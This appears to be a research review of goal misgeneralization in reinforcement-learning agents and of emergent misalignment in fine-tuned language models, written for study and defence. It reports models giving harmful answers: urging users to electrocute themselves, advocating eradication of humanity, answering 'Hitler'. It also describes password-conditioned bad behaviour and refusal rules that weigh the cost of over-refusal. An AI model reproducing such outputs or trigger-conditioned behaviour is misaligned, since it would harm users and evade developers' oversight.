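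The table also assumes that we can predict what an agent does next (its policy) from which outcomes count for it (its goal). During training, an agent with the goal "yellow AND line" was never in a maze without a yellow line, so it didn't learn to stand still when there isn't one. Brown and Young's agents lost 0.1 points for every step that didn't reach the goal, which if anything discouraged waiting. An agent with the narrower goal might therefore go to the nearest match out of habit, and we would mistake its goal for a broader one.

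*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related distinction between a planning agent's model of how the world works and its model of what is rewarding. A better model of the world helps an agent reach its goal, even when the goal is wrong, but it would not help an agent that sees nothing to pursue.

Researchers may also overlook conjunctive goals because of how they define goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares how likely an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal with how likely it would be if the agent were a simple device reacting to whatever is in front of it. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and a 7% probability for a mostly random path. An agent that requires both features might wander in much the same way as the second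 path when neither object has both. Researchers would then record a failure of capability, so published cases of goal misgeneralization probably under-represent conjunctive goals. Shah and colleagues' definition would handle this case better because it counts an agent as capable of a task if the agent can do it well after a little further training. To apply that definition, however, researchers have to do the extra training and can't rely on watching the agent.

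### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Let A be "there is a coin here" and B be "this is the end of the level". An agent with the goal A would have gone to the coin, and an agent with the goal A OR B usually would have too, because the coin tends to come first. A AND B is harder to exclude, since an agent that wants a coin at the end of the level might run to the end to look for one. The single-feature rule B fits best, though perhaps not perfectly. The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than if it had been invisible, so the coin may have had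 a small weight.

Another test counts against B as well. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, which fits the ordinary levels but not this one, while "move right" fits both. Anyone who had listed "coin" and "end" as the candidate features would have made the wrong forecast, whichever form of rule they expected. This is a practical consequence of the dependence on vocabulary that grue illustrates.

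The network also may not have had a single goal. Training produced both a policy and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference. On levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent kept running. The critic therefore suggests that the goal was to reach the wall, while the behaviour suggests that it was to move right, and the behaviour is the better guide to what the agent will do.

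Agents missed the coin much less often when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Running to the end still worked on the other 98%, so inductive bias alone did not determine which goal the agents learned once the rewards gave even weak evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a training method that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short also makes proxy goals less likely.

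### Monster Gridworld

In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster runs into it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster hits a shielded agent, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters by the later steps, but this one kept collecting shields. It ended up with more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

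Here the intended goal contains a conjunction, because collecting a shield is worthwhile only if a shield is available and there are monsters to guard against. The proxy omits the condition about monsters. The ambiguity has a different source from that of the yellow lines, where the two features varied together, because the presence of monsters hardly varied at all. That makes it more like shininess for a network that has seen only shiny objects, and a network biased towards low polynomial degree would be expected to ignore such a feature.

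The agent's behaviour fell between preferring shields only when there were monsters and preferring them always. It may have learned a weaker, graded version of the condition, perhaps from the few moments in training without monsters. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of candidate goals, which fits this result better than a choice between two rules. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which did include periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

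### The maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. An agent that went to the corner square would have missed the cheese in most mazes, so this is another case where the obvious proxy did not fit the training perfectly.

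They tested the network on about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. In the rest it usually went to the corner, and sometimes to neither. An agent whose goal was only the cheese, or only the corner, would have made the same choice every time. An agent that required both would have had no target unless the cheese was near the corner.

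Three distances predicted whether the network would go to the cheese with 82% accuracy. The forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier account of the same project, gives the details of a similar analysis with four distances:

- The network was more likely to choose cheese that was close to the top-right corner. This was the strongest effect.
- It was more likely to choose cheese that was a short walk from the fork.
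- It was more likely to choose cheese that was close to the fork in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the walk.
- It was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was far from the corner.

The strongest effect, that cheese counts for more when it is near the corner, fits either a partial conjunction or an additive rule. Under an additive rule, cheese and nearness to the corner have separate weights, so cheese near the corner gets some of both, while cheese far away gets only the first. The post describes the effect of the fork's distance from the corner as puzzling because the opposite was expected. We would expect this effect from an agent that accepts either target and dislikes long trips, though it appeared only after allowing for the other distances.

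The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain as a goal. Because of the walls, straight-line distance doesn't determine how long the agent must walk, so an agent that chose between outcomes and planned a route would have no reason to use it. The effect is a property of the policy, so even a complete description of which outcomes this network favours would leave out part of what determines where it goes.

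The network's internal activity gives some evidence against a conjunction. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 in a middle layer, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity of these channels with activity from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The forum post describes a cruder intervention, which measured how the network's activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, then subtracted that difference while the network was running. The network mostly stopped going to the cheese and headed for the top right instead. If its goal had required cheese and corner together, removing the cheese signal should also have stopped it from heading for the corner.

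### Simplicity, order of learning and context

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* applies its guess about simpler goals to CoinRun and Monster Gridworld. "Go to the end" should take fewer parameters to encode than "pick up the coin and go to the end". "Collect shields and apples" is likewise simpler than "collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples". This explains why agents drop conditions but not which one they drop, because "pick up the coin" is as short as "go to the end".

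The post notes that counting parameters applies to policies rather than goals, and it assumes that simple goals allow simple policies. Focusing on policies helps its argument in CoinRun, because moving right is a much simpler policy than finding a coin that could be anywhere, even though the two goals are equally simple to state. The maze agent fits the argument less well, because it kept both the mechanisms for tracking cheese and an attraction to the corner, and neither alone accounts for its choices.

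A comment under the post suggests looking instead at the order in which a network learns things. In CoinRun, moving right could earn reward before the agent had learned to recognise a coin. Once the agent was reaching the end almost every time, recognising the coin would have added little reward. Langosco and colleagues make a compatible suggestion, that agents may learn a proxy because it comes up more often than the reward itself, as the keys did.

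The two explanations often predict the same thing. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which regrew more slowly when fewer were left. The agent first learned to chop whatever it could, and wiped out the trees in most copies of the environment. It learned to spare them only after a long period of almost no reward. The forum post treats this as a simple goal giving way to a more complex one, and as reproducible because it happened across 256 copies. But one agent was acting in all 256, so this is a single training run. The order of events may also explain why the simple goal came first, since getting better at chopping always increased the agent's reward while it was bad at it.

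Brown and Young's experiments can partly separate the explanations, because they trained many agents on two goals in succession. Swapping the order of the goals changed the result considerably when they shared a colour or a shape, but made little difference when they had nothing in common. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses, apparently because its existing attraction to red was already mostly enough to draw it to red crosses. A preference for simple goals doesn't obviously explain why the order mattered, since the set of goals was the same either way.

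Across all the agents, the order of the two training stages mattered less than which stages they were. Brown and Young scored their models by how far the predicted choices were from the real ones, with 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. Their main model scored 0.151. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, and a version that used only the last stage scored 0.204. These figures concern the order of training stages, whereas the comment was about what a network learns first within one stage.

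The forum post on the maze agent proposes a third account, in which training produces several drives, or "shards", and the situation determines how strongly each is active. This account predicted the effect of straight-line distance before the effect was tested, which counts in its favour. Most of the other results do not clearly distinguish it from an additive rule that includes distance as a feature. The difference would show if the weights changed with the situation, for example if cheese mattered more in mazes where the corner was out of reach.

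### From Boolean tasks to mazes

To predict a model's goals, we would need to carry over the tendency of networks to rely on the easiest feature and sometimes to add up the evidence from two, rather than a preference for AND or OR. There are good reasons to doubt that even this tendency would carry over to reinforcement learning. An agent that sees pixels has to find its own features, and in CoinRun it found one that nobody had listed. An agent's behaviour also determines what it learns from next. The tree-chopping agent, for example, saw environments without trees only because it had cut them down.

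Brown and Young's results are nonetheless encouraging. They tested each agent on 24 kinds of object, made from four colours and six shapes. For each agent, giving every object its own value reduced the error from 0.368 to 0.092. Giving each colour and shape a value and adding the two reduced it to 0.125. So the additive description gives 88% of the improvement that separate values give.

Conjunctions could account for some of the remaining 12%. Brown and Young also tried a model that predicts values from training history and includes a separate term for each combination of features, such as "red and cross". It scored 0.161, worse than the main model's 0.151, but it also left out how training on one feature affects the value of others. A fairer comparison is with the additive model that has the same omission, which scored 0.177. The combination terms therefore improved the predictions, including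 those for agents held back from the fitting.

The benefit mostly disappears if we consider only which of two objects an agent prefers and not whether it reaches either. Combinations therefore seem to matter mainly for predicting when an agent will go to nothing. A modest conjunctive component would produce this pattern, because some of the value would belong to the exact combination. An object with only one of the two features would then be less attractive than if the features' values simply added up, and the agent would more often leave it alone. The published scores don't test this explanation directly.

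The weights carry over to new settings much less well than the additive form does. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the experiment with the yellow gem and the red line and found that changing only the random seed could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. The paper traces this to an arbitrary choice of colour channel. An agent can learn to detect yellow through either the red or the green channel, but if it relies on green, it may not notice the red line, whereas with red it could see both objects. An apparent preference for colour over shape may therefore be a preference for a single colour channel.

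### What a forecast would look like

Brown and Young's main model is precise enough to predict what their agents would do with a single object, a case that their test mazes, which always held two, didn't cover. In the model, training on a goal g changes the value of every object x according to its similarity to g:

v(x) = v₀(x) + (1/τ − v₀(g)) × s(x, g)/s(g, g)

Here v₀ is an object's value before training, s is a measure of similarity fitted to the agents' choices, and τ is a constant, fitted as 0.698, that reflects how imperfectly the agents pursue their goals. The formula raises the value of g itself to 1/τ, or 1.43. The probability that the agent goes to a lone object is 1/(1 + e^(−v)). With the fitted numbers, these formulas give the following probabilities.

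| Only object in the maze | Agent trained on red crosses | Agent trained on red diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 81% | 49% |
| Red diamond | 28% | 81% |
| Blue cross | 64% | 15% |
| Blue diamond | 14% | 44% |

The agent trained on red crosses is close to following the single-feature rule "cross". It usually goes to a blue cross and usually ignores a red diamond. The agent trained on red diamonds is almost exactly between AND and OR, with slightly less than an even chance of going to an object that has only one of the two features. Both columns assume the same type of network and the same training algorithm. Only the shape of the target differs, and the cross is the most noticeable shape for these networks. An architecture may therefore have no single preferred form of rule, since the same additive tendency can look like a single-feature rule for one pair of features and like a mixture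 of AND and OR for another.

The order of training matters here too. According to the same formula, an agent trained first on red diamonds and then on red crosses would go to a lone blue cross 31% of the time, compared with 55% if the order were reversed.

These percentages are predictions from a fitted model and could be wrong for a particular agent. When one of two objects was clearly more popular, the model identified it about 88% of the time. But the real agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, a bigger gap than the model predicts. Testing the predictions would only require running the existing agents in mazes with one object.

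Forecasts of this kind can extend to training that the model was not fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents trained on one goal, it predicted the choices of agents trained on two with an error of 0.185, about half the 0.378 from treating all outcomes as equally likely. But these results all come from one type of network in one type of maze, with objects that researchers had built out of a colour and a shape. To make such forecasts for an agent in a less tidy environment, researchers would first have to identify the features.

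Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their results don't show how much chance contributes. The experiment with different random seeds suggests that chance can contribute a lot, and about one in 500 of its agents were outliers in how they learned to solve the task. A developer who trains a single large model gets only one sample from this distribution. Knowing the usual form of the proxy goal would help the developer estimate how likely the model is to have a goal of that form, but a careful developer would still want to test the model on separating examples.

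## Language models trained on narrow data

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of new examples. In every example, the answer was code with a security hole that the user had not asked for. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to people who weren't asking about programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many kinds of bad behaviour on unrelated prompts, the effect is called emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even answers that express odd tastes in art and music.

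### Fine-tuning as an ambiguous training set

Suppose every training example is a harmful answer to someone asking for medical advice. Let A be "the user asks for advice" and M be "the topic is medical". A and M are both true in every example, so training settles only one of the four rows of the truth table. Of the 16 possible rules for when to answer harmfully, 8 fit the data. The table below lists five of them.

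| Rule for when to answer harmfully | Medical advice (training) | Financial advice | Story set in a hospital | "What is your one wish?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND M | harmful | good | good | good |
| A | harmful | harmful | good | good |
| M | harmful | good | harmful | good |
| A OR M | harmful | harmful | harmful | good |
| Always | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |

Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment with eight questions from Betley and colleagues. In one, the user offers to grant the model a wish. Harmful answers to that question fit only the last rule in the table.

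But the models don't follow that rule strictly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time without coding cues in the prompt and 65% of the time with them. The cues would have made no difference to a model that ignored context, and a model that strictly required a coding context would have answered well without them. Instead, the cues multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about seven. An additive rule would produce this pattern if training had raised the score for misaligned answers on every prompt and raised it further on prompts that evoke coding.

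The table leaves out one advantage of the narrow rule. Earlier training taught the model to give good answers on all topics, so only the narrow rule fits both the old examples and the new ones. But fine-tuning normally computes errors only on the new examples, so nothing corrects the model if its answers on other topics get worse.

### A context that never varies

Every training example contains the context, so requiring it can't improve the fit. For example, a single unit could score a harmful answer as wm + c, where m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. If w starts at 0 and c at −4, a harmful answer initially has a probability of 1.8% on every topic.

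Training on harmful medical answers raises w and c equally. The score has to rise by 8 for the probability of a harmful answer to a medical question to reach 98%, so w ends at 4 and c at 0. The score for a financial question is c, so the probability of a harmful answer there is now 50%. The training loss would be the same if the whole rise had gone into w (the narrow solution) or into c (the broad one).

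With more features, the share of the change that carries over to a new prompt depends on how much that prompt has in common with the training prompts. Suppose ten equally strong features describe a medical question, and nine of them, such as being in English and asking for help, also describe a financial question. Then 90% of the change carries over, and the probability of a harmful answer to the financial question rises to 96%. If the two questions share only three features, the probability rises to 17%. The coding matters here too, because if m is −1 for other topics, the changes in w and c cancel out and nothing carries over.

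When the context is the same in every training example, training doesn't favour making the behaviour conditional on it, but how far the behaviour spreads still depends on how the network represents the context. The low-degree account's stronger prediction, that a network will ignore a constant feature altogether, doesn't fit the gap between 20% and 65%.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, came close to testing this directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same meaningless marker in every prompt, then tested it without the marker. If the model had learned to misbehave only when the marker was present, the broad misalignment would have disappeared, but it remained. It also remained when they replaced the marker with a sentence about writing code for users.

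By contrast, training models with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and testing them without it almost eliminated the broad misalignment. These models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so a language model can learn the narrow behaviour without most of the broad misalignment.

The toy unit suggests why the meaning of the instruction matters. If an instruction already raises the score to 3, training only has to add 1 to reach 4. Even if all of that increase carried over to prompts without the instruction, their score would rise only from −4 to −3, and the probability of a harmful answer from 1.8% to 4.7%. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a more general version, in which the implied reward for an answer grows with the logarithm of q/π, where q is the answer's probability in the training data and π is the probability that the model already gives it.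 A prompt that raises π therefore leaves less for training to change.

Constant text can become a condition even when its meaning is irrelevant. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven experiments of this kind, some with irrelevant prompts such as a fact about Venus. In some experiments, removing the irrelevant prompt at test time partly or fully suppressed what the model had learned, including, in one case, emergent misalignment from insecure code. When they taught a model to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts had no such effect.

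Replacing a fixed instruction with thousands of rephrasings usually made the learned behaviour spread more. This may be because the model ties part of what it learns to a fixed instruction, and varied wording leaves fewer features that appear in every example. The results come from one training run per condition, so some differences between experiments may be due to chance.

### Why the broad solution is easier to find

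Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, reports that Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Dubiński and colleagues add that the two solutions correspond to distinct patterns in the network's internal activity, and that fine-tuning produces the broad one by default.

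The toy unit shows one way a narrow solution could be less efficient. With nine shared features and one specific to medicine, the narrow solution has to raise a single weight by 8, so the sum of squared changes is 64. Spreading the same rise over all ten weights gives a sum of 6.4. Gradient descent on medical examples changes all ten weights equally, so it reaches the more efficient solution. The narrow solution would be more efficient if most of the features were specific to medicine.

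Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training one model on risky financial advice with 29 different learning schedules, which set how the size of the training steps changes over time. No run produced clearly better behaviour on other topics without a higher training loss. This suggests that the broad solution isn't an accident of one schedule. But changing the step size adds nothing to training that favours the narrow solution, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether other methods could produce it.

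The starting model also affects which questions get harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues scored the harmlessness of answers to more than 1,400 everyday questions and found an average correlation of 0.30 between the fine-tuned models' scores and those of the original pre-trained model. The network's internal response to a question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. Which questions get harmful answers also depends on the dataset used to train the model.

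### How far the behaviour spreads

If misalignment spreads to new prompts through features they share with the training data, it should fade as prompts become less like that data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* with 822 prompts from real users. They measured how far each prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity, then scored how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer was. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts further from the training data tended to get less harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

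The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the best result. They also found that open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the advice datasets, which might explain part of the correlation for those datasets, but not for insecure code.

Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they changed the format of the training data but kept its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer functions, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average.

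Some researchers explain emergent misalignment as a switch to an evil persona. When Li and colleagues told the original models to act evil, how harmful the answers were had almost no consistent relationship with how close the prompt was to the training data, so fine-tuning must do something different from that instruction. This result doesn't rule out a persona that becomes more active as prompts get closer to the training data.

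Sometimes the behaviour spreads only to closely related topics. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on questions where choosing by sex is appropriate, such as which animals to breed. On questions about fairness between people, the rate of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. On the eight questions from Betley and colleagues, the rate stayed at or below 2%. The models had mostly dropped the condition "the choice is about animals" without becoming harmful in general. The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, which probably made the effect larger. In a similar experiment on privacy, however, the effect persisted after they reworded the questions.

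Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the training domain. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score.

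Training on Qwen3.8-27B converged, but the model's rate of bad behaviour rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method reached less of this model because it adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of the 64 layers. If so, whether a model keeps the narrow condition may depend on which weights developers train.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, argue that emergent misalignment is brittle. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the third stage did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the third stage did make the model misaligned again. The difference in length therefore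 explains the apparent removal, but not the original misalignment.

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate of emergent misalignment, and that this explains much of the disagreement about whether mixing in harmless data prevents it.

### Models that learn the condition

If a model carries a behavior beyond its training context because that context never varied, varying the context should teach the model to treat it as a condition for the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The others were harmless and contained no fish. Afterwards the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned,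 as were 4.3% of the answers to a question about making money in the maritime industry.

The narrow rule here has two conditions: the prompt is about fish, and it asks for a recipe. Only the first varied in training, because every example asked for a recipe. The model kept the fish condition and partly dropped the recipe condition, as we would expect if training does not push a model to learn a condition that every example meets. The low rates mean the model did not drop the recipe condition completely.

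A small amount of varied data can be enough to make misaligned answers rare on standard questions. When ordinary conversations made up 10% of the training data and insecure code made up the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of these questions, but the rate was 25% when the prompt included an instruction to answer in the form of a Python string. The instruction also made the prompts longer, which might explain some of the difference, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same instruction.

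The varied data have to be relevant to the condition. Bakman and colleagues added up to four times as many general safety examples as training examples, but this did not reliably reduce the misaligned answers about privacy. Adding good answers about privacy reduced the misaligned ones substantially. The good privacy answers are separating examples, whereas a model with a bad rule about user data can still refuse to help with a crime.

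### What this implies about AND and OR

When a model misbehaves outside its training context, that context wasn't necessary for the misbehavior. This counts against the conjunction, but it doesn't show a bias toward OR. A model following "A OR M" would still answer well when a prompt has neither feature, and models with emergent misalignment often answer such prompts badly. The rule "always" is both the shortest rule in the table and the one that covers the most cases, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the bias is toward short rules or broad ones.

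A dataset that Dubiński and colleagues took from earlier work is more like the yellow lines and red gems. It has 90 personal questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, and all 90 include an unusual formatting instruction. The other 3,000 examples are ordinary ones, with neither the personal questions nor the instruction. A model trained on this data normally gives its name as ChatGPT. When the researchers asked for its name with the formatting instruction, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. With the same instruction, 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

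A personal question alone was therefore not enough, which is evidence against OR. The results fit either the single-feature rule "formatting instruction" or a weak form of AND. They may be weak evidence about logical form, though, because a fixed phrase is much easier to detect than a type of question, and networks tend to rely on the easier feature.

Language models can also keep a condition that the training data don't require. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models to show a bad behaviour when a prompt contained both a request for it and a password. The training data also included good answers to ordinary prompts and to requests with no password or a wrong one. The data apparently did not include ordinary prompts with the correct password, so the single-feature rule "password" and the conjunction "request AND password" both fitted the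 data.

In tests, the password without the request produced much less of the bad behaviour than the two together, so the models mostly followed the conjunction. This is probably because the request already encouraged the behaviour before training, while the password meant nothing on its own. The models preferred a conjunction to a single feature, but this wasn't a test of AND against OR. The training data ruled out OR because it included good answers to the request without the password.

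## Choosing which rule is learned

Developers have some influence over which rule a model learns, but they first have to decide which one they want. A preference for AND makes a system more cautious if the rule determines when it may act, and less cautious if the rule determines when it must refuse.

### Permission and prohibition

Suppose an assistant should take an action only if it is both approved and reversible. In training, every action it should take has both properties, and every action it should refuse has neither. An assistant that learns the conjunction will refuse an approved but irreversible action, while one that learns the disjunction will take it.

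Now suppose the assistant should refuse any request that is deceptive or dangerous, but every such request in training is both. The disjunction is the cautious rule here, because an assistant that learned the conjunction would help with a dangerous request as long as the user was honest about it.

By De Morgan's law, "refuse if deceptive or dangerous" is the same rule as "help only if honest and safe". A learner that prefers AND for whatever counts as a yes, as people sorting boxes seemed to, would therefore be cautious if it were learning when to help, but if it were learning when to refuse, it would refuse only requests that were both deceptive and dangerous. A single unit trained on balanced examples, with a feature's presence coded as 1, tends to learn OR, so it would refuse cautiously but help with any request that was either honest or safe. Neither preference is safe in both cases,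 though developers may be able to shift it by changing the coding or the balance of positive and negative examples.

The cautious rule isn't always better. Suppose 60 actions are approved but not reversible, 40 are reversible but not approved, and 90% of each kind would be harmless. Taking a harmful action counts as a loss of 20, and refusing a harmless one counts as a loss of 1.

| Rule for acting | Harmful actions taken | Harmless actions refused | Total cost |
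|---|---|---|---|
| Approved AND reversible | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Approved | 6 | 36 | 156 |
| Approved OR reversible | 10 | 0 | 200 |

The conjunction is wrong about 90 of the 100 actions but has the lowest total loss. If the loss from a harmful action were only 5, the disjunction's total would be lower, at 50. In general, if a harmful action has loss h and a needless refusal has loss r, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the action is harmless exceeds h/(h + r). With the values in the table, that threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

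### Conservative concepts

If mistaken actions are much worse than mistaken refusals, developers might want a system that stays close to the positive examples. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this the problem of conservative concepts. They imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that fits might also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to produce. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set. Under that rule, the system couldn't make a screwdriver, because it can't copy any of those exactly.

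Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the range between these extremes with a category that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. "Odd numbers" is simple but covers infinitely many cases. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" covers nine numbers, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" covers seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" covers four, but it isn't simple and never applies to anything new.

Taylor and colleagues suggest defining the conservative concept as everything that is unambiguously positive. For the yellow lines, those are the objects that all four fitting rules accept, so the conservative concept is the conjunction. But if ten features always occur together in training and every possible rule is a candidate, only objects with all ten are unambiguously positive. If each feature appears independently in half of new objects, the system will accept only one in 1,024. To get a more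 useful concept, developers have to exclude some candidate rules, for example by specifying that a screwdriver's shade of paint doesn't matter.

Developers therefore need to know which features can safely vary, but not which ones might stop occurring together. This can be an advantage, as in Arbital's example of a system that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. A learner that looks for the simplest rule has no reason to exclude poison unless it has seen poisoned burritos, and seeing one poison may not teach it to avoid another. A conservative learner needs only examples of good burritos that happen not to be poisonous.

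A comment on the Arbital page suggests training a simple classifier with a large penalty for false positives, such as 100 times the penalty for false negatives. None of the four rules for the yellow lines makes an error in training, so the penalty can't rule any of them out, but it could still affect gradient training. By the earlier formula for a single unit, weighting the negative examples 100 times as heavily lowers the score of a yellow gem by ½ ln 100, or 2.3. With balanced examples and presence coded as 1, the probability of a yes falls from 59% to 12%. With more than two features, though, the penalty eventually matters only for inputs with exactly half the features, and the unit still accepts anything with more than half.

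Developers should apply conservatism to the concept of an allowed action, because a conservative concept of a dangerous request would lead a system to refuse only close copies of the dangerous requests in training. Even then, a powerful system that searches for the best option within a narrow concept might find a dangerous one. Arbital suggests having the system flag unusual steps in its plans so that a person can check them. Taylor and colleagues leave open whether any natural notion of a conservative concept lies between the simplest concept and the narrowest.

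### How many separating examples are enough

A more direct approach is to add examples that only the intended rule gets right. Taylor and colleagues retell a story about an army's neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but had only learned to recognise the weather. In the story, all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days. One labelled photograph of an American tank in sunshine would have ruled out the weather rule. Taylor and colleagues want systems that detect such gaps and request the missing label.

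The number of examples needed depends on what developers already know about the rule. Suppose ten features always occur together, and the intended rule is a conjunction of some of them. Ten examples, each missing a different feature, are enough to identify the rule, because the answer is "no" exactly when the missing feature is required. For a disjunction, ten examples are also enough if each has only one feature, different every time. If the rule could be anything, developers have to label all 1,022 combinations in which some features are present and others are missing. In each case, someone has to know which features to separate.

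An ideal learner could identify the rule from these numbers of examples. A network may need many copies of each one, because ignoring a rare kind of example adds little to its training loss.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to give rare levels more weight by using minimax-regret training. An agent's regret on a level is the highest expected score any agent could get there minus its own expected score. Ordinary training raises the average score, while minimax-regret training aims to minimize the largest regret. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the agent scores 0 on the distinguishing 1% of levels, its average loss is 0.01 but its largest regret is 1.

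They prove that an agent trained in this way can't do badly when the mix of levels changes:

1. The agent's average regret on any new mix of levels is at most its largest regret.
2. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable value for the largest regret is 0.
3. If training gets within ε of that value, the agent's average score on any mix of levels is within ε of the best possible.

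The guarantee covers only the levels available to the training method. It is also weaker if the agent can't see everything, because then even the best agent may have some regret.

In practice, training can only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two methods that keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them. One only selects from levels it has come across, while the other also makes small changes to them. The comparison was ordinary training on randomly drawn levels. The environments were three kinds of maze:

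- **Cheese in the Corner:** the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy is to go to the corner.
- **Cheese on a Dish:** the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish.
- **Keys and Chests:** as in Langosco and colleagues' version, the proxy is to collect keys instead of opening chests. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, while test levels have ten keys and three chests.

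The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

| Environment | Share at which ordinary training worked | Results of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | All versions worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | Worked at some lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | Worked at lower shares with exact regret, but one version did worse than ordinary training |

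The required share varies between tasks, and 2% was enough in CoinRun, so developers can't rely on a fixed number.

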